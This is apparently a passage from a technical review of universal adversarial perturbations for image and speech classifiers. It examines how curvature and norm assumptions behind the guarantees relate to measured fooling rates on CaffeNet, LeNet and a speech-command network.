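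A vector of Euclidean norm L has a largest entry between L/√d, if it changes every colour value equally, and L, if it changes only one. With κ = 0.01, a 100-dimensional subspace and δ = 0.1, the theorem for curved boundaries guarantees a perturbation with a Euclidean norm of about 34 times the distance to the boundary, or 1,750 in CaffeNet's pixel values. Its largest entry could be anything from 4.5 to 1,750, while colour values only go up to 255.

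Starting from the pixel limit doesn't help either. A limit of 10 allows every vector with a Euclidean norm up to 10, and some with norms as high as 3,930. These two norms are 0.2 and 77 times the typical distance from an image to the decision boundary. At 0.2 times that distance, no perturbation can fool a typical image, while at 77 times, the theorem would need only weak curvature.

The gap is smaller if the subspace isn't concentrated on a few pixels. The entries of a random vector from it are then roughly Gaussian, and the largest of the 154,587 entries is about 4.6 times the typical one. A vector of norm 1,750 would have a largest entry of about 20. An attacker can reduce the largest entry by keeping only the sign of each entry and giving every entry the same size. The resulting vector has a cosine of about 0.8 with the original, so changes of about 5.6 per colour value are enough to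 produce a component of 1,750 in the original direction.

This argument assumes that the rest of the sign pattern, which lies mostly outside the subspace, has little effect on the label. That is plausible if the boundary is nearly flat in most directions, but the theorem does not cover it. Gradient methods avoid the conversion. Khrulkov and Oseledets, for example, solve directly for the best pattern under the pixel limit.

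### Averages and almost all images

The theorem for curved boundaries requires a condition to hold for almost every image. The LeNet experiment averaged the curvature over directions and then reported only the mean and standard deviation over 1,000 images, but the mean can be positive even if many images violate the condition.

The mean κ can be positive even when the boundary bends away near many images. Suppose κ is 0.02 near 700 of the images and −0.02 near the other 300, which gives a mean of 0.008. If κ were 0.008 near every image, the theorem would guarantee a universal perturbation of about 42 distances that fools at least 90% of images (with m = 100, δ = 0.1 and β = 0). But near the 300 images with negative κ, a sideways step never reaches the boundary in the quadratic model. The only sign of this problem in the summary figures is the standard deviation of 0.018, which is more than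 twice the mean.

Averaging over directions is less of a problem, because a random vector in 100 dimensions has components in all of them. If the boundary near an image has a curvature of 0.2 in ten directions of the subspace and −0.01 in the other ninety, the average is 0.011, and the curvature is negative along only about 8% of random vectors.

The requirement also doesn't have to hold for every image. As with the flat theorem, images that violate the conditions lower the guaranteed fooling rate only by their share. In the example at 42 distances, 300 violations lower the guarantee from 90% to 60%. LeNet's measured fooling rate of 85% suggests that few images violated the conditions in practice, though some could have changed labels for reasons other than curvature.

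Published plots of class scores have the same limitation. Jetley and colleagues show the median with a band from the 30th to the 70th percentile, which leaves out 60% of the images.

Universal perturbations consistently fool some classes less often than others. In the speech network, they almost never changed the label of recordings in the dominant class, because they pushed those recordings further into it. With 12 classes, a single dominant class exempts about a twelfth of the recordings, but with 1,000 equally common classes it would exempt only a thousandth. Silence was also hard to fool, with a fooling rate of 8% to 18% across all the runs, while rates for some other classes reached 69%. Gupta and colleagues found a similarly wide spread across ImageNet classes.

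### A near counterexample in speech

A network that has universal perturbations but whose boundary normals have nothing in common would be a direct counterexample to the idea of shared normals. The speech network studied by Vadillo and colleagues comes close. Its inputs and universal perturbations are waveforms of 16,000 numbers. The group computed DeepFool perturbations for individual recordings and collected them in a matrix, as in the CaffeNet experiment. The singular values decayed almost exactly like those of random vectors, so no small set of directions stood out.

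The normals could still share a weak common component. The plot covers about 2,000 singular values, and for that many random columns the largest would be about 1.35. If every normal also had a component of 0.02 along one shared direction, the largest value would rise to only about 1.41, according to random-matrix theory. If the boundaries were flat, a perturbation along that direction would have to be 50 times as long as the distance to a boundary to cross it, compared with about 126 times for random noise. A nearly random spectrum is therefore compatible with a universal perturbation two and a half times shorter than noise, but not with one ten times shorter.

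The sharing may also become visible only after the data are represented differently. Before the waveform reaches the network's layers, a fixed transformation turns it into 3,960 coefficients that describe its frequency content over time. When Vadillo and colleagues converted the individual perturbations to these coefficients, the singular values decayed quickly, but so did those of random waveform noise after the same conversion. Because a fast decay can come from the way the data are represented, it is poor evidence about decision boundaries on its own.

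The two cases differ more clearly in their fooling rates. The group drew random vectors from the span of the leading singular vectors, scaled them to a norm of 100, and added them to the coefficients. The universal perturbations have about the same norm in this representation. The average fooling rate was about 48% with up to 100 singular vectors from the individual perturbations, and 17% with singular vectors from random noise. For 62% of the first 50 singular vectors, more than 80% of the fooled recordings also received one of the expected labels, "left" or "unknown".

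Enlarging the subspace to 500 dimensions lowered the fooling rate to 18%. The larger subspace still contains all the useful directions of the smaller one, yet random vectors from it did no better than ones based on noise. The flat theorem allows for this, because its bound grows as √m and the test kept the norm fixed. But the fall is steeper than the simplest flat model predicts. If every normal lay within the first 100 directions and every boundary were equally far away, a rate of 18% in 500 dimensions would correspond to about 34% in 100, which is lower than the observed rate. Additional boundaries, curvature or differences in distance to the boundaries could explain the discrepancy.

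The speech results are evidence against the idea that universal perturbations generally require the decision boundary's normals to lie in a small subspace of the raw input space. They do not test the theorem about curved boundaries, because Vadillo and colleagues did not measure curvature. They suggest studying it in later work.
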